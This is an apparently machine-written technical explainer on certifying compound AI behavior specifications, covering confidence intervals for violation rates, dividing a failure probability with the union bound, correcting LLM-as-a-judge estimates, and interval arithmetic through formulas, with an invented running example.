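# Combining uncertainty bounds in AI behavior specifications that have many parts

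## What a compound specification says and what a bound on it promises

A behavior specification for an AI system is a statement of how the system should act, precise enough that test data could count against it. "On prompts from this distribution, at most 2% of the assistant's answers are harmful" qualifies, because someone can sample prompts and count the harmful answers. "The assistant rarely produces harmful text" is too vague, because it doesn't define "rarely" or say which prompts it covers. Developers also publish long documents about how their models should behave, and researchers measure how well models follow them, but a sentence in such a document becomes a specification in this narrow sense only when someone restates it as a limit on a rate.

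Nobody can run every possible prompt, so tests can only estimate the true rates. *Lumos* (2025), a framework for certifying language-model systems, therefore writes specifications as probabilities over a distribution of inputs. For example, a specification might require that a response to a harm-eliciting prompt is safe with probability at least 0.99. The certifier draws independent prompts, counts the safe responses and computes an interval for the unknown probability. This is routine statistics for a single rate, but it is harder when a specification contains several uncertain rates, some of them inside formulas, and the whole specification needs one verdict with one stated confidence level.

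### The parts of a specification

A base quantity is a number that a tester estimates directly from test data, such as the violation rate on one kind of prompt. It is an expectation, or long-run average. For example, if each refusal scores 1 and every other answer scores 0, the expectation of the score is the refusal rate. A requirement is a single inequality that compares a formula over base quantities with a threshold. A compound specification joins several requirements with "and" or "or".

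A small grammar is enough to write all of this down:

- A term is a base quantity, a constant, or any combination of terms by addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, absolute value, minimum or maximum.
- A requirement has the form "term ≥ constant" or "term ≤ constant".
- A specification is a single requirement, or two specifications with "and" or "or" between them.

*Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2018) uses much the same grammar for fairness requirements. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Seldonian Interface GUI documentation* lists similar building blocks, including minimum, maximum and absolute value, for users who prefer dragging boxes to typing formulas. A typical expression, from a UMass tutorial on the same family of methods, is the absolute difference between the false positive rates for men and for women, minus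 0.01. The behavior is undesirable whenever this expression is above zero.

Some requirements written as a single condition are compound specifications. The inequality |x| ≤ c holds exactly when x ≤ c and −x ≤ c both hold. An upper limit on the maximum of ten violation rates is equivalent to ten upper limits joined by "and", while a lower limit on the maximum is equivalent to ten lower limits joined by "or", because only one rate has to reach it. Counting the written inequalities can therefore understate how many conditions must hold at once.

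### What the failure probability refers to

Suppose a tester finds 20 harmful answers among 2,000, an observed rate of 1%. A second sample of 2,000 prompts would probably give a different count, even though the assistant hasn't changed. A confidence interval is the usual way to express this uncertainty. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) starts from the statistician Jerzy Neyman's definition, in which a 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals have a 95% probability of containing the true value over repeated sampling, whatever that value is.

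A procedure's coverage is how often its intervals contain the true value over repeated samples. The failure probability, δ, is the largest allowed chance that a stated bound is wrong. A 95% interval has δ = 0.05.

The chance in that definition comes from the random draw of test data, whereas a violation rate is a property of the system. If the harmful-output rate is 0.02, then 2% of prompts from the distribution produce harmful text, whether or not anyone tests the system. If δ is 0.05, then up to 5% of test campaigns of this design would yield a wrong bound. Choosing a smaller δ makes the bound more trustworthy but does not change how harmful the assistant is.

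Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, give an example in which both probabilities appear. A user wants a tumor classifier that calls a malignant tumor benign at most 0.1% of the time. Any given classifier either meets that limit or does not, and they do not consider it meaningful to ask for the probability that it does. Instead, δ bounds how often the random data would lead the learning algorithm to return a classifier that breaks the limit.

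A 95% confidence level is the probability, before the data are in, that the procedure will produce an interval containing the true value. People easily mistake it for the probability that the interval at hand contains the true value, an error Morey and colleagues call the fundamental confidence fallacy. Their simplest counterexample is a silly but legitimate procedure for estimating a mean from two observations. If the first observation is larger than the second, the procedure reports the whole number line; otherwise it reports an empty interval. It has a 50% chance of covering the true mean before the data arrive, but afterwards anyone can tell whether the reported interval contains it.

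Suppose a certifier works at δ = 0.05 and receives 100 assistants, all of which violate the specification. The certifier should expect to issue at most five certificates, all of them wrong. So "certified at δ = 0.05" means that the procedure would rarely certify a violating assistant, not that this assistant complies with probability 95%. Bayesian credible intervals do have that second meaning, but, as *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains, they require a further assumption, a prior distribution that describes how plausible each value was before seeing the data.

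### Valid, conservative and vacuous bounds

A procedure is valid if its coverage is at least 1 − δ under its stated assumptions. The 95% holds only when every assumption behind the calculation is correct. A common assumption is that the test prompts are drawn independently from the distribution given in the specification.

A procedure is conservative if it is valid but gives wider bounds than necessary for the data. Thomas and colleagues describe bounds from Hoeffding's inequality as conservative. The inequality holds for any distribution over a known range, and that generality makes the bounds wider. Thomas and colleagues also allow methods such as Student's t-test, which usually give much tighter bounds but rely on assumptions that may be false for the problem.

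Whether a bound is conservative can depend on the quantity being estimated. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The textbook interval around a simple average is valid for generalized accuracy. It is much wider than necessary for benchmark accuracy, because it allows for random variation in which questions were chosen, and the questions in a fixed test don't vary. A specification about future users nearly always concerns the wider population.

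A vacuous bound, such as a lower bound of zero on a probability, is true but uninformative. Validity alone is easy to achieve. Thomas and colleagues let an algorithm return "No Solution Found" when it has too little data, and they note that an algorithm that always returns this trivially satisfies their guarantee. A certifier who never certifies anything is likewise valid. Among valid methods for combining bounds, the better ones are therefore those that can certify more.

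Several bounds can often be combined using the union bound, also known as Boole's inequality: the probability that at least one of them fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities. For example, if each of three bounds fails in 50 of 1,000 repetitions of the whole test, then at most 150 repetitions contain a failure. The number reaches 150 only when no two bounds ever fail together. It is 50 if they always fail together and about 143 if the failures are independent. The union bound holds in all of these cases, so it can be used without knowing how the failures are related.

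Guaranteeing each constraint separately does not guarantee, with the same confidence, that they all hold together. In the framework of Thomas and colleagues, each constraint has its own δ and holds with probability at least 1 − δ. If three constraints each have a δ of 0.05, the chance that at least one fails can be as high as 0.15. A user who needs all the constraints to hold together has to write them as a single joint constraint.

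### A running example

Consider an assistant that must meet three requirements, with an overall failure probability of 0.05. All the figures are invented. The specification is "R1 and R2 and R3":

- R1: the true compliance rate θ is at least 0.90, where θ = (p + q0 − 1)/(q0 + q1 − 1).
- R2: the refusal rates on harmless requests in two languages differ by at most 0.05, or |u − v| ≤ 0.05.
- R3: the harmful-output rate is at most 0.02, or h ≤ 0.02.

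The formulas contain six base quantities. Each symbol stands for the true, unknown rate, and the last column holds its estimate.

| Symbol | Meaning | Test data | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | rate at which a language-model judge calls answers compliant | 1,860 of 2,000 | 0.93 |
| q1 | judge's rate of recognising compliant answers | 190 of 200 | 0.95 |
| q0 | judge's rate of recognising violations | 170 of 200 | 0.85 |
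| u | refusal rate on harmless requests, first language | 120 of 2,000 | 0.06 |
| v | refusal rate on harmless requests, second language | 90 of 2,000 | 0.045 |
| h | harmful-output rate | 20 of 2,000 | 0.01 |

The two languages have separate prompts, and we assume the labels behind u, v and h are correct. The number 0.05 has two unrelated meanings. In R2 it is a tolerated gap between two of the assistant's refusal rates, and as δ it is a tolerated chance that the test data mislead the certifier.

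The assistant's estimates meet every requirement. The refusal gap is 0.015, the harmful-output rate is half its limit, and the estimate of θ is 0.975. These estimates are not enough for a certificate, because a certifier who only compared estimates with thresholds could be wrong about half the time. An assistant whose true harmful-output rate was slightly above 2% would still give 40 or fewer harmful answers in about half of all samples of 2,000.

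### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

R1 is the difficult requirement because nobody observes θ directly. Human review of thousands of answers is slow and expensive, so evaluators commonly have a second language model label each answer, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge. The judge rejects some compliant answers and approves some violations, so its approval rate p depends on both kinds of error as well as on θ.

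The law of total probability untangles them. An approved answer is either compliant or a violation, and the two cases together account for all approvals. The first case has probability q1 × θ: the answer is compliant, and the judge recognises it as such. The second has probability (1 − q0) × (1 − θ): the answer is a violation, and the judge misses it. Adding the two gives

p = q1·θ + (1 − q0)·(1 − θ).

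Multiplying out and collecting the terms in θ gives

p = (q0 + q1 − 1)·θ + (1 − q0).

Subtract 1 − q0 from both sides, divide by q0 + q1 − 1, and the result is the formula in R1:

θ = (p + q0 − 1)/(q0 + q1 − 1).

With the estimates from the table, this is 0.78/0.80 = 0.975. To check this, we can recompute the number of approvals. At that rate, 1,950 of the 2,000 answers are compliant and 50 are violations. The judge approves 95% of the compliant answers, about 1,852, and 15% of the violations, about 8, which adds up to the 1,860 in the table.

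The formula comes from medicine. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Rogan and Gladen showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave the formula to correct it. They call q1 the test's sensitivity and q0 its specificity. Lee, Zeng and colleagues applied the formula to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026).

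Leaving out the correction can do more damage than any shortage of data. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with q0 = 0.7 and q1 = 0.9, using 1,000 test answers and 200 human-labelled cases, 10,000 times at each of 21 values of the true rate. Intervals around the raw approval rate had coverage near zero at all but a few of those values, while intervals around the corrected estimate had coverage close to the intended 95%. More test answers would not correct the raw rate, since they only narrow the interval around the wrong number. For that judge, the raw rate is too high when the true rate is below 0.75 and too low when it is above. The invented judge has the same crossing point, so its raw rate of 0.93 is below the corrected 0.975.

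The denominator, q0 + q1 − 1, is Youden's J, a standard summary of how good a test is. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when J is small. In the running example J is 0.80, so an error of 0.01 in p moves θ by 0.0125. If J were 0.20, the same error would move θ by 0.05. At J = 0 the judge approves violations at the same rate as compliant answers, so its verdicts carry no information about θ.

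The inputs can also contradict each other. If q1 were 0.92 instead of 0.95, with everything else unchanged, the formula would return about 1.01, which is impossible for a rate. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that a value outside the range from 0 to 1 means the sensitivity and specificity used could not together have produced the observed rate. The invented data are close to this limit, since p cannot exceed q1 when J is positive, and the estimates are 0.93 for p and 0.95 for q1.

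Edwards and colleagues also give an example of where the uncertainty tends to come from. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself. Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, which was estimated from only 32 people without HIV, and a large test set cannot make up for having so few cases with known answers.

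Finally, the correction depends on the judge recognising compliant answers and violations at the same rates among the 2,000 test answers as among the human-labelled cases. Lee and colleagues stress that the proportion of violations may differ between the two sets, so it does not matter that half of the labelled cases are violations when very few of the test answers are. But if the labelled violations were cruder than the real ones, the estimate of q0 would be too high, and no interval computed from those 200 cases would reveal the error.

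Real evaluations are much like the invented one. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The paper then applied the correction, assuming that both rates were constant across 65,704 pairs.

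### From six estimates to one verdict

Using six estimates to decide whether to certify the assistant takes three steps. The first is to replace the estimate of each base quantity, such as 0.85 for q0, with an interval that contains the true value except with some small probability. The second is to make the six intervals hold at once. Together they form a six-dimensional confidence box, and the probability that at least one interval misses its true value must not exceed the overall limit of 0.05. The third is to use the formulas to find the lowest θ, the largest refusal gap and the highest harmful-output rate possible within the box.

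If the box contains the true values and every point in it satisfies R1, R2 and R3, then the assistant satisfies them too. A certificate can therefore be wrong only if the box misses the true values, which has probability at most 0.05. However, the box can include violating points even when the assistant satisfies all three requirements. This can happen because the intervals are wide, because the error allowance is split among six quantities, or because the arithmetic in the third step counts impossible combinations, such as q0 having one value in the numerator and another in the denominator. The certifier must then withhold the certificate, and the developer can either collect more data or find a tighter way to combine the bounds.

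## Bounding each quantity and dividing the error allowance

Before applying any formula, a certifier has to choose which kind of interval to compute for each base quantity and how much of the overall failure probability each interval may use. The kind of interval matters far more. It determines whether R3 passes for the invented assistant, whereas dividing the allowance well usually reduces the data needed by only a few percent.

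### Intervals for a single rate

Suppose the certifier divides δ = 0.05 equally among the six base quantities, so that each interval may fail with probability 0.05/6, or about 0.0083. Hoeffding's inequality requires only that the scores are independent, have the same mean and lie between 0 and 1. In the form that Bastani and colleagues give, the true mean lies within

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of the average of n scores, except with probability at most δ. Here ln is the natural logarithm and δ is the share of this one interval. For the harmful-output rate h, n is 2,000 and 2/δ is 240, so ε = √(5.48/4,000) = 0.037. Adding this to the estimate of 0.01 gives an upper limit of 0.047, and R3 fails.

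No set of 2,000 answers could have passed, because even with no harmful answers the upper limit would be 0.037, above the permitted 0.02. With an observed rate of 1%, the certifier would need about 27,400 prompts. The formula contains n and δ but not the observed rate, so it must hold for the most variable scores possible, which occur when the rate is near 50%. Those scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with about 0.1 at a 1% rate.

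The Clopper–Pearson interval makes use of the observed rate. It relies on the fact that a count of independent yes-or-no outcomes follows a binomial distribution. If k of n answers are harmful, the upper limit is the rate r at which a count of k or fewer would have probability exactly δ/2:

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) · r^j · (1 − r)^(n−j) = δ/2,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers out of n. The lower limit is the rate at which a count of k or more would have probability δ/2. For 20 harmful answers in 2,000, the upper limit is about 0.017, and R3 passes.

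This procedure is valid because the upper limit falls below the true rate only when the count is so low that the true rate would produce a count that low or lower with probability less than δ/2. The same argument applies to the lower limit, so the probability that either limit is wrong is at most δ. The procedure is slightly conservative because counts are whole numbers, so their tail probabilities rarely equal δ/2 exactly.

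The table gives both kinds of interval for all six quantities, each with a failure probability of 0.05/6.

| Symbol | Estimate | Hoeffding | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.93 | 0.893 to 0.967 | 0.914 to 0.944 |
| q1 | 0.95 | 0.833 to 1 | 0.895 to 0.982 |
| q0 | 0.85 | 0.733 to 0.967 | 0.772 to 0.910 |
| u | 0.06 | 0.023 to 0.097 | 0.047 to 0.075 |
| v | 0.045 | 0.008 to 0.082 | 0.034 to 0.059 |
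| h | 0.01 | 0 to 0.047 | 0.005 to 0.017 |

The better interval helps most where the rate is close to 0 or 1, so it helps least with q0, which is the furthest from either end and is estimated from only 200 cases.

Many evaluations use a normal approximation instead, which puts the limits at

estimate ± z · √(estimate · (1 − estimate) / n),

where z comes from the normal curve and is 2.64 for this share of the allowance. The upper limit for h is then 0.016. That looks better than Clopper–Pearson, but the interval is not valid. A certifier who used it would pass R3 with up to 26 harmful answers in 2,000. An assistant with a true rate of 2% gives 26 or fewer about 1.2% of the time, nearly three times the 0.42% that the interval is supposed to allow on that side.

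Small samples and rare events make the approximation much worse. If a tester runs 100 prompts and sees no harmful answers, the estimate and the square root are both 0, so the interval shrinks to a single point. The tester would then certify a limit of 2%, or any other limit. But an assistant whose true rate is 2.1% produces no harmful answers in 100 prompts about 12% of the time. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the same data extends up to 3.6%, which is above the 2% limit, so a tester using it would correctly ask for more data.

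Clopper–Pearson applies only to yes-or-no scores. Some judges grade answers on a scale, say from 0 for harmless to 1 for very harmful, and until recently the valid options for such scores were either wide or complicated. Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026), in *Combining e-values using demi-supermartingales*, settled an old conjecture about bounded means and obtained an interval with an explicit formula. Let A_k be the average, over all possible groups of k scores, of the product of the scores in the group. The lower limit is the largest value, over k from 1 to n, of

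((δ/2) · A_k)^(1/k).

The upper limit comes from applying the same formula to one minus each score and subtracting the result from 1. In large samples the total width is about 2σ√(2 ln(2/δ)/n), where σ is the true standard deviation of the scores. Hoeffding's width is the same expression with σ = 0.5, so at a harm rate of 1% the new interval is about a fifth as wide. With the 20 harmful answers in 2,000, the upper limit is about 0.019, which is low enough to pass R3.

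For yes-or-no scores, the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit leaves little room for improvement. *Towards Automated Confidence Bound Provers and Searchers* (Phan and Learned-Miller, 2026) constructs the best possible lower limit among those that never fall when the sample average rises. This limit is the smallest mean among all distributions under which an average at least as high as the observed one has probability above δ. When scores can only be 0 or 1, it equals the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit, so no other valid lower limit that never falls as the count of 1s rises can be tighter, including Hoeffding's.

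### Proof and cost of the union bound

The six intervals now have to hold at once. Let N be the number of intervals that miss their true values in a given test campaign. If at least one interval misses, N is at least 1; otherwise N is 0. Either way, the indicator of "at least one miss" is no larger than N, and taking averages over test campaigns gives

P(at least one miss) ≤ E[N] = δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_m.

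The last step holds because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, whether or not the terms are related. This proves the union bound, so the certifier can use any shares that add up to 0.05.

Because δ enters Hoeffding's formula through a logarithm and then a square root, small shares cost little. Dividing δ equally among m quantities multiplies each half-width by

√(ln(2m/δ) / ln(2/δ)).

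With δ = 0.05, this factor is 1.22 for six quantities, 1.50 for 100 and 1.87 for 10,000. Tighter intervals widen by a somewhat larger factor. When the sample is large and the rate is not extreme, Clopper–Pearson widths approximately match those from the normal distribution, and dividing the allowance among 100 quantities widens them by a factor of about 1.78.

In a specification with many quantities, splitting the data widens the intervals more than the union bound does. If 100 quantities share a fixed number of prompts, each gets a hundredth of them, which makes every interval ten times as wide. The union bound widens each interval by a further factor of 1.5.

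How much of the error allowance the union bound wastes depends on how the estimates are related. If all six samples are independent, the chance that every interval holds is the product of the separate chances, so each equal share can be 1 − 0.95^(1/6) = 0.00851 instead of 0.00833. This change, called the Šidák correction, shortens Hoeffding intervals by about 0.2%, which hardly justifies having to defend the independence assumption. With independent estimates, the plain union bound has a failure probability of at most 4.9%, slightly below the 5% the certifier allowed.

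The waste is much greater when estimates are strongly correlated. Suppose a tester scores the same 2,000 answers under 100 almost identical definitions of harm. The intervals will nearly always fail together, so the chance of at least one failure could be close to 0.0005, a hundredth of the 0.05 the certifier allowed. Each interval could have used almost the whole 0.05, so the Hoeffding intervals are about 1.5 times as wide as they needed to be. To avoid this, the certifier needs a method that accounts for the correlation, such as a joint confidence region.

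### Savings from better bookkeeping

Some careless ways of dividing the allowance give a share to parts of a formula that cannot cause an error. The simplest example is a constant, such as a threshold of 0.90, which has no uncertainty and needs no interval. Software that walks through a formula and halves δ at every plus or minus sign will give constants a share unless it treats them differently. *Variants*, the documentation of a small project based on the Seldonian framework of Thomas and colleagues, describes a fix, which is to give the whole allowance to the other side when one side of an operator is a constant.

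A quantity q0 that appears several times in the formula also needs only one share. Its interval either contains the true value or doesn't, however often q0 appears, so N in the proof above counts it once. *Variants* gives an example in which a quantity appears three times, with shares of δ/2, δ/4 and δ/8. The software can compute one interval with the combined share of 7δ/8 instead of three separate intervals. With δ = 0.05 and Hoeffding intervals, the widest of the three would be 23% wider than the combined one.

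VeriFair, the tool of Bastani and colleagues, handles constants correctly but counts a repeated quantity every time it appears. It divides the allowance by the total number of appearances of base quantities in the specification. In the running example, R1 contains p, q1 and two copies of q0. R2 becomes two inequalities, each containing u and v, and R3 contains h. These six quantities appear nine times in total, so VeriFair would give each appearance a share of 0.05/9, making Hoeffding intervals about 4% wider than necessary.

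One-sided limits save a little more of the error allowance. R3 restricts h only from above, so the lower end of its interval is irrelevant. R1 needs only one end of each of three intervals, because the worst case for the compliance rate θ combines the lowest p, the highest q1 and the lowest q0. θ rises with the judge's approval rate p. A higher q1 means the judge recognises more of the compliant answers, so the same number of approvals implies fewer compliant answers. A lower q0 means the judge misses more violations, so more of its approvals went to non-compliant answers. R2 limits the gap in both directions, so it needs both ends of the intervals for u and v.

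The union bound works for single ends as well as whole intervals. Only eight of the twelve ends matter, so each of those can have a failure probability of 0.05/8 = 0.00625 instead of 0.05/12 = 0.00417. This narrows the Hoeffding margins by almost 4% without any new data. The certifier has to work out the directions before seeing the data, or check that they hold for every value the remaining limits allow.

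### Equal and optimised splits

*Fairness-Aware Programming* (Albarghouthi and Vinitsky, 2019) describes a Python library that monitors a decision procedure while it is in use. The programmer writes a fairness requirement next to the code, and the library reports a violation once there is enough data to establish one. Every time an operation combines two uncertain quantities, the library adds their failure probabilities. The paper leaves open how to divide the error allowance, and its worked example splits 0.1 into 0.05 each for the numerator and denominator of a ratio.

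In one simulation, the library needed about 8,000 decisions to establish that qualified women received a high-salary prediction at less than 0.9 times the rate of qualified men, when the true ratio was about 0.7. Much of the possible improvement would come from a narrower interval. Albarghouthi and Vinitsky's version of Hoeffding's inequality also has to cover comparisons between pairs of decisions, and for an ordinary rate it gives an interval twice as wide as the usual one. Doubling the width quadruples the data needed, a far larger increase than any reasonable split of the error allowance could cause. They note that tighter inequalities are available.

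VeriFair always splits equally. Maneriker, Burley and Parthasarathy (2023), in *Online Fairness Auditing through Iterative Refinement*, present AVOIR, a tool that asks a numerical solver for the best split. As new observations arrive, the solver looks for the smallest total failure probability at which the current data settle the specification. The tool stops when that total is within the allowance. Both tools use a wider relative of Hoeffding's interval that remains valid however often someone looks at the data, with half-width

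ε(δ, n) = √([0.6 · ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + (5/9) · ln(24/δ)] / n).

The case for optimising the split rests on an example with two rates, estimated from 1,550 and 310 observations. The error allowance is 0.1, and the two half-widths may add up to at most 0.2. If each rate gets 0.05 of the allowance, the half-widths are 0.0624 and 0.1379, which add up to 0.2004 after rounding, and the certificate just fails. The best split gives the rate with 310 observations about 2.35 times the share of the other, which lowers the sum to 0.1996, and the certificate just passes. Maneriker and colleagues say the larger share goes to the rate with more observations, but their own formula gives the opposite result.

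Extra allowance narrows the interval most where the interval is widest. At the best split, moving a little allowance from one quantity to another no longer changes the total width. For Hoeffding-type intervals, this means each quantity's share is roughly proportional to 1/√n, where n is its sample size, provided the quantities affect the formula equally. A quantity with one-fifth the sample size should therefore get about √5 ≈ 2.2 times the share.

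The example also shows that the choice of split makes little difference. With two more observations in the smaller group, the equal split would also have passed. Even an impossible split that gave the full 0.1 to both rates would only reduce the sum to 0.1938, so no division of the allowance could have reduced the sum by more than about 3%.

The measured savings are modest too. In the first test, AVOIR monitored a language model that predicted students' ratings of professors, comparing the rates at which women and men were predicted to score above three stars. It reached a verdict in 2.5% fewer steps than with VeriFair's rules. The specification contains two distinct rates, each appearing twice. If the baseline gave a separate share of the error allowance to each of the four appearances, giving one equal share to each rate instead would have reduced the required data by more than 5%, without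 a solver.

The larger saving came from US census data, where the specification limited the gaps in high incomes between men and women and between white and non-white people. Maneriker and colleagues could not establish the original limit of 0.5 for the gap between men and women, so they raised it to 0.55. AVOIR then needed 870 steps, compared with 960 for the equal split, a saving of about 9%. The race requirement was so easy to establish that the solver assigned 0.135 of the 0.15 error allowance to the sex requirement. Optimising the split saves the most when requirements differ this much in difficulty.

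### Splits chosen from the data

The solver picks the shares after seeing the data, which creates a problem for AVOIR's guarantee. If someone chooses a share of 0.03 beforehand, the interval misses its true value at most 3% of the time, but it may miss more often if the solver chose 0.03 because of how the sample turned out. In their validity proof, Maneriker and colleagues apply the inequality as though the solver's shares were fixed numbers.

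Another step of the proof fails. AVOIR gives every quantity the entire error allowance until it reaches a verdict, which produces narrower intervals than the final shares would. The proof requires these early intervals to be at least as reliable as the final ones, but the inequality it uses to show this is reversed. Unlike the choice of split, which affects the verdict, this error affects the intervals a user sees before the verdict.

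Choosing the split from the data can do harm, depending on the specification. Suppose a specification limits the difference between two rates, and each rate's half-width depends only on its sample size and its share of the error allowance. The solver can then certify the specification if and only if the narrowest possible combined interval fits within the margin. The split that gives this interval depends on the sample sizes, not the answers, so the certifier could have calculated it before scoring anything. AVOIR's two-rate example is therefore sound for a single analysis at fixed sample sizes.

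Moving allowance between requirements joined by "and" is also harmless when the goal is to certify. Suppose the certificate for "A and B" is wrong because A is false. Then A must have passed its own test with a share of the allowance no larger than the whole δ. If the division inside A's test was fixed, a false A passes at the full δ with probability at most δ, so the wrong certificate is no more likely than that. The solver gave nearly all of the allowance to one census requirement, but this did not by itself weaken the guarantee.

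AVOIR's written rule for "or" can produce wrong certificates more often than the error allowance permits, because it lets the solver satisfy the conditions for either side. Suppose a specification requires the refusal rate to be at most 5% in the first language or in the second. A solver that minimises the total share of the error allowance will assign all of it to whichever language happened to look better. If both languages violate the limit and each would pass a test at δ = 0.05 by luck 5% of the time, then with independent samples the certificate is wrong with probability 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. With ten languages, the probability rises to 40%.

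The same thing can happen with "and" when the tool reports violations, because "A and B is violated" means "A is violated or B is violated". For a ratio, the best split depends on the data, because the uncertainty depends on the estimates as well as the sample sizes. When monitoring a stream, AVOIR solves the problem again after each batch, and the best split can change as the groups grow at different rates. An interval that is valid at every sample size at once needs a single share of the error allowance for the whole stream.

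Even so, the chance of at least one miss among m quantities is at most mδ. Every share is at most δ, and an interval with a smaller share contains the interval with a larger one, so any miss is also a miss at the full δ. AVOIR's adaptive inequality is also quite conservative, so its real error rates are probably well below what these calculations allow. But a certificate states a particular δ, and the proof does not establish that δ for every specification the tool accepts.

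The simplest solution is to choose the split in advance. The certifier usually knows the planned sample sizes and can use the 1/√n rule, or can base the split on a small pilot test and leave the pilot data out of the final analysis. Choosing in advance loses nothing in AVOIR's two-rate example, because the best split can be calculated from the sample sizes alone.

A certifier who wants to choose the split after seeing the data can write down a finite list of splits beforehand and choose from it. For each quantity, the certifier finds the largest share it receives in any split on the list, and these largest shares must add up to at most δ. This is enough because a miss under the chosen split is also a miss at that quantity's largest share, and the largest shares are fixed before the data are seen.

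For example, if a list contains the splits (0.05, 0.05) and (0.03, 0.07), the largest shares are 0.05 and 0.07, which add up to 0.12. To stay within an allowance of 0.1, the certifier has to divide every share by 1.2. In AVOIR's example, the better of the two reduced splits gives a combined half-width of 0.2013, which is worse than the 0.2004 from an equal split. For an "or" of two single-rate requirements, if the list includes the options of giving the whole allowance to either side, the certifier has to halve both shares, which gives an equal split.

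## Carrying intervals through a formula

The certifier now has an interval for each of the six base quantities, but R1 limits θ and R2 limits |u − v|, and it doesn't yet have an interval for either of those. Interval arithmetic computes an interval for a formula's result from the intervals for its parts. It is easy to automate and uses none of the error allowance, but the resulting interval can be very loose. For R1, the basic rules give a lower limit of about 0.77 on θ, although θ is at least 0.90 everywhere in the same confidence box.

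### The rules and their proof

Suppose x lies between a and b, and y lies between c and d. The rules are:

| Result | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | a + c | b + d |
| x − y | a − d | b − c |
| x · y | smallest of ac, ad, bc, bd | largest of ac, ad, bc, bd |
| x / y, if 0 is not between c and d | smallest of a/c, a/d, b/c, b/d | largest of a/c, a/d, b/c, b/d |
| absolute value of x | a if a ≥ 0, −b if b ≤ 0, otherwise 0 | larger of −a and b |
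| min(x, y) | min(a, c) | min(b, d) |
| max(x, y) | max(a, c) | max(b, d) |

The difference x − y is smallest when x is as low as possible and y is as high as possible, so the second rule pairs a with d. When y is fixed, the product xy changes linearly with x, so its extremes are at the ends of x's interval. The same holds for y when x is fixed, which leaves only four combinations of endpoints to check. The rules also cover constants, which are intervals of zero width.

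To see why the rules are safe, draw the formula as a tree, with base quantities and constants as the leaves and an operation wherever branches meet. Suppose every base quantity lies in its interval. Each rule covers every combination of inputs within their intervals, including the true one, so the lowest operations produce intervals that contain their true results. Those results are the inputs to the next operations up, and the argument repeats until it reaches the top. The final interval therefore contains the true value of the formula whenever the box holds, and

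P(final interval contains the true value) ≥ P(box holds) ≥ 1 − δ.

The certifier can apply any number of formulas to the same box without dividing δ again, because all the resulting intervals are correct whenever the box contains the true values.

The proof doesn't depend on these rules. In *On Bounding and Approximating Functions of Multiple Expectations using Quasi-Monte Carlo*, Sorokin and Rathinavel (2023) bound formulas over several averages in the same two stages, first dividing the error allowance equally and then combining the intervals. They let the user supply the functions that compute the final limits, and require only that these limits enclose the formula's true value whenever the base intervals enclose the true averages. A user who knows something about the formula can therefore replace the basic rules with a tighter calculation and keep the same guarantee.

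### The Seldonian safety test

The Seldonian framework of Thomas and colleagues is the best-known use of this method in machine learning. A Seldonian algorithm splits its data in two, using one part to train a candidate model that is predicted to pass a safety test and the other to run the test. The split keeps the test data independent of the choice of candidate, since a model fitted to that data could look safer than it is. A certifier who receives a finished assistant needs only the safety test.

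The early algorithms could only handle constraints that were themselves a single average. Giguere (2021), in *Safe and Practical Machine Learning*, describes an interface that accepts a typed formula instead. Applied to R2 with the Clopper–Pearson intervals from the previous section, it works as follows:

1. The user types |u − v| − 0.05. The requirement holds if this expression is at most 0.
2. A parser turns the text into a tree. The leaves u and v feed a subtraction, which feeds an absolute value, which feeds a second subtraction with the constant 0.05.
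3. The software computes an interval for each base quantity: 0.047 to 0.075 for u, and 0.034 to 0.059 for v.
4. It carries the intervals up the tree. The difference u − v lies between −0.012 and 0.041, its absolute value between 0 and 0.041, and the whole expression between −0.05 and −0.009.
5. The upper limit is below 0, so R2 passes. If it had been above 0, the algorithm would have returned "No Solution Found".

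With Hoeffding intervals, the final upper limit would be 0.039 and R2 would fail.

UMass' *Advanced Topics*, a tutorial on these algorithms, notes that software can determine from the tree whether a base quantity needs one limit or two, which automates the saving from one-sided limits. The tutorial also lists as a weakness that the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" without a reason. The model may violate the constraint, there may be too little data, or two constraints may contradict each other. The interval arithmetic may also have been too loose, in which case the model would have passed with a tighter calculation on the same box. Collecting more data is a laborious way to fix loose arithmetic, particularly since a fresh attempt needs new safety data.

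A mistake in a rule can do more harm than loose bounds. Giguere's printed division rule gives the first quotient as a/b, but it should be a/c. If x lies between −2 and −1 and y between 1 and 4, the printed rule gives an interval from −1 to 2, but x/y can be as low as −2. A program that copied this rule could issue false certificates no matter how much data it had.

### What the experiments found

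Giguere checked whether the limits hold as often as they should, using a model that predicted who would reoffend among 5,278 people convicted of crimes. The data came from a dataset published by the news organisation ProPublica. The true value of every fairness measure was known because the whole population was known. Giguere drew 1,000 samples of 1,000 people each and computed upper limits from every sample at δ = 0.05 for five definitions of fairness, using both Hoeffding and Student's t intervals.

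In all ten cases, at least 95% of the upper limits were above the true value. A procedure with coverage of exactly 95% would have fewer than 950 successes in about half of such experiments, so reaching 950 in all ten suggests that the real coverage was above 95%. The t intervals gave tighter limits than Hoeffding's for every definition.

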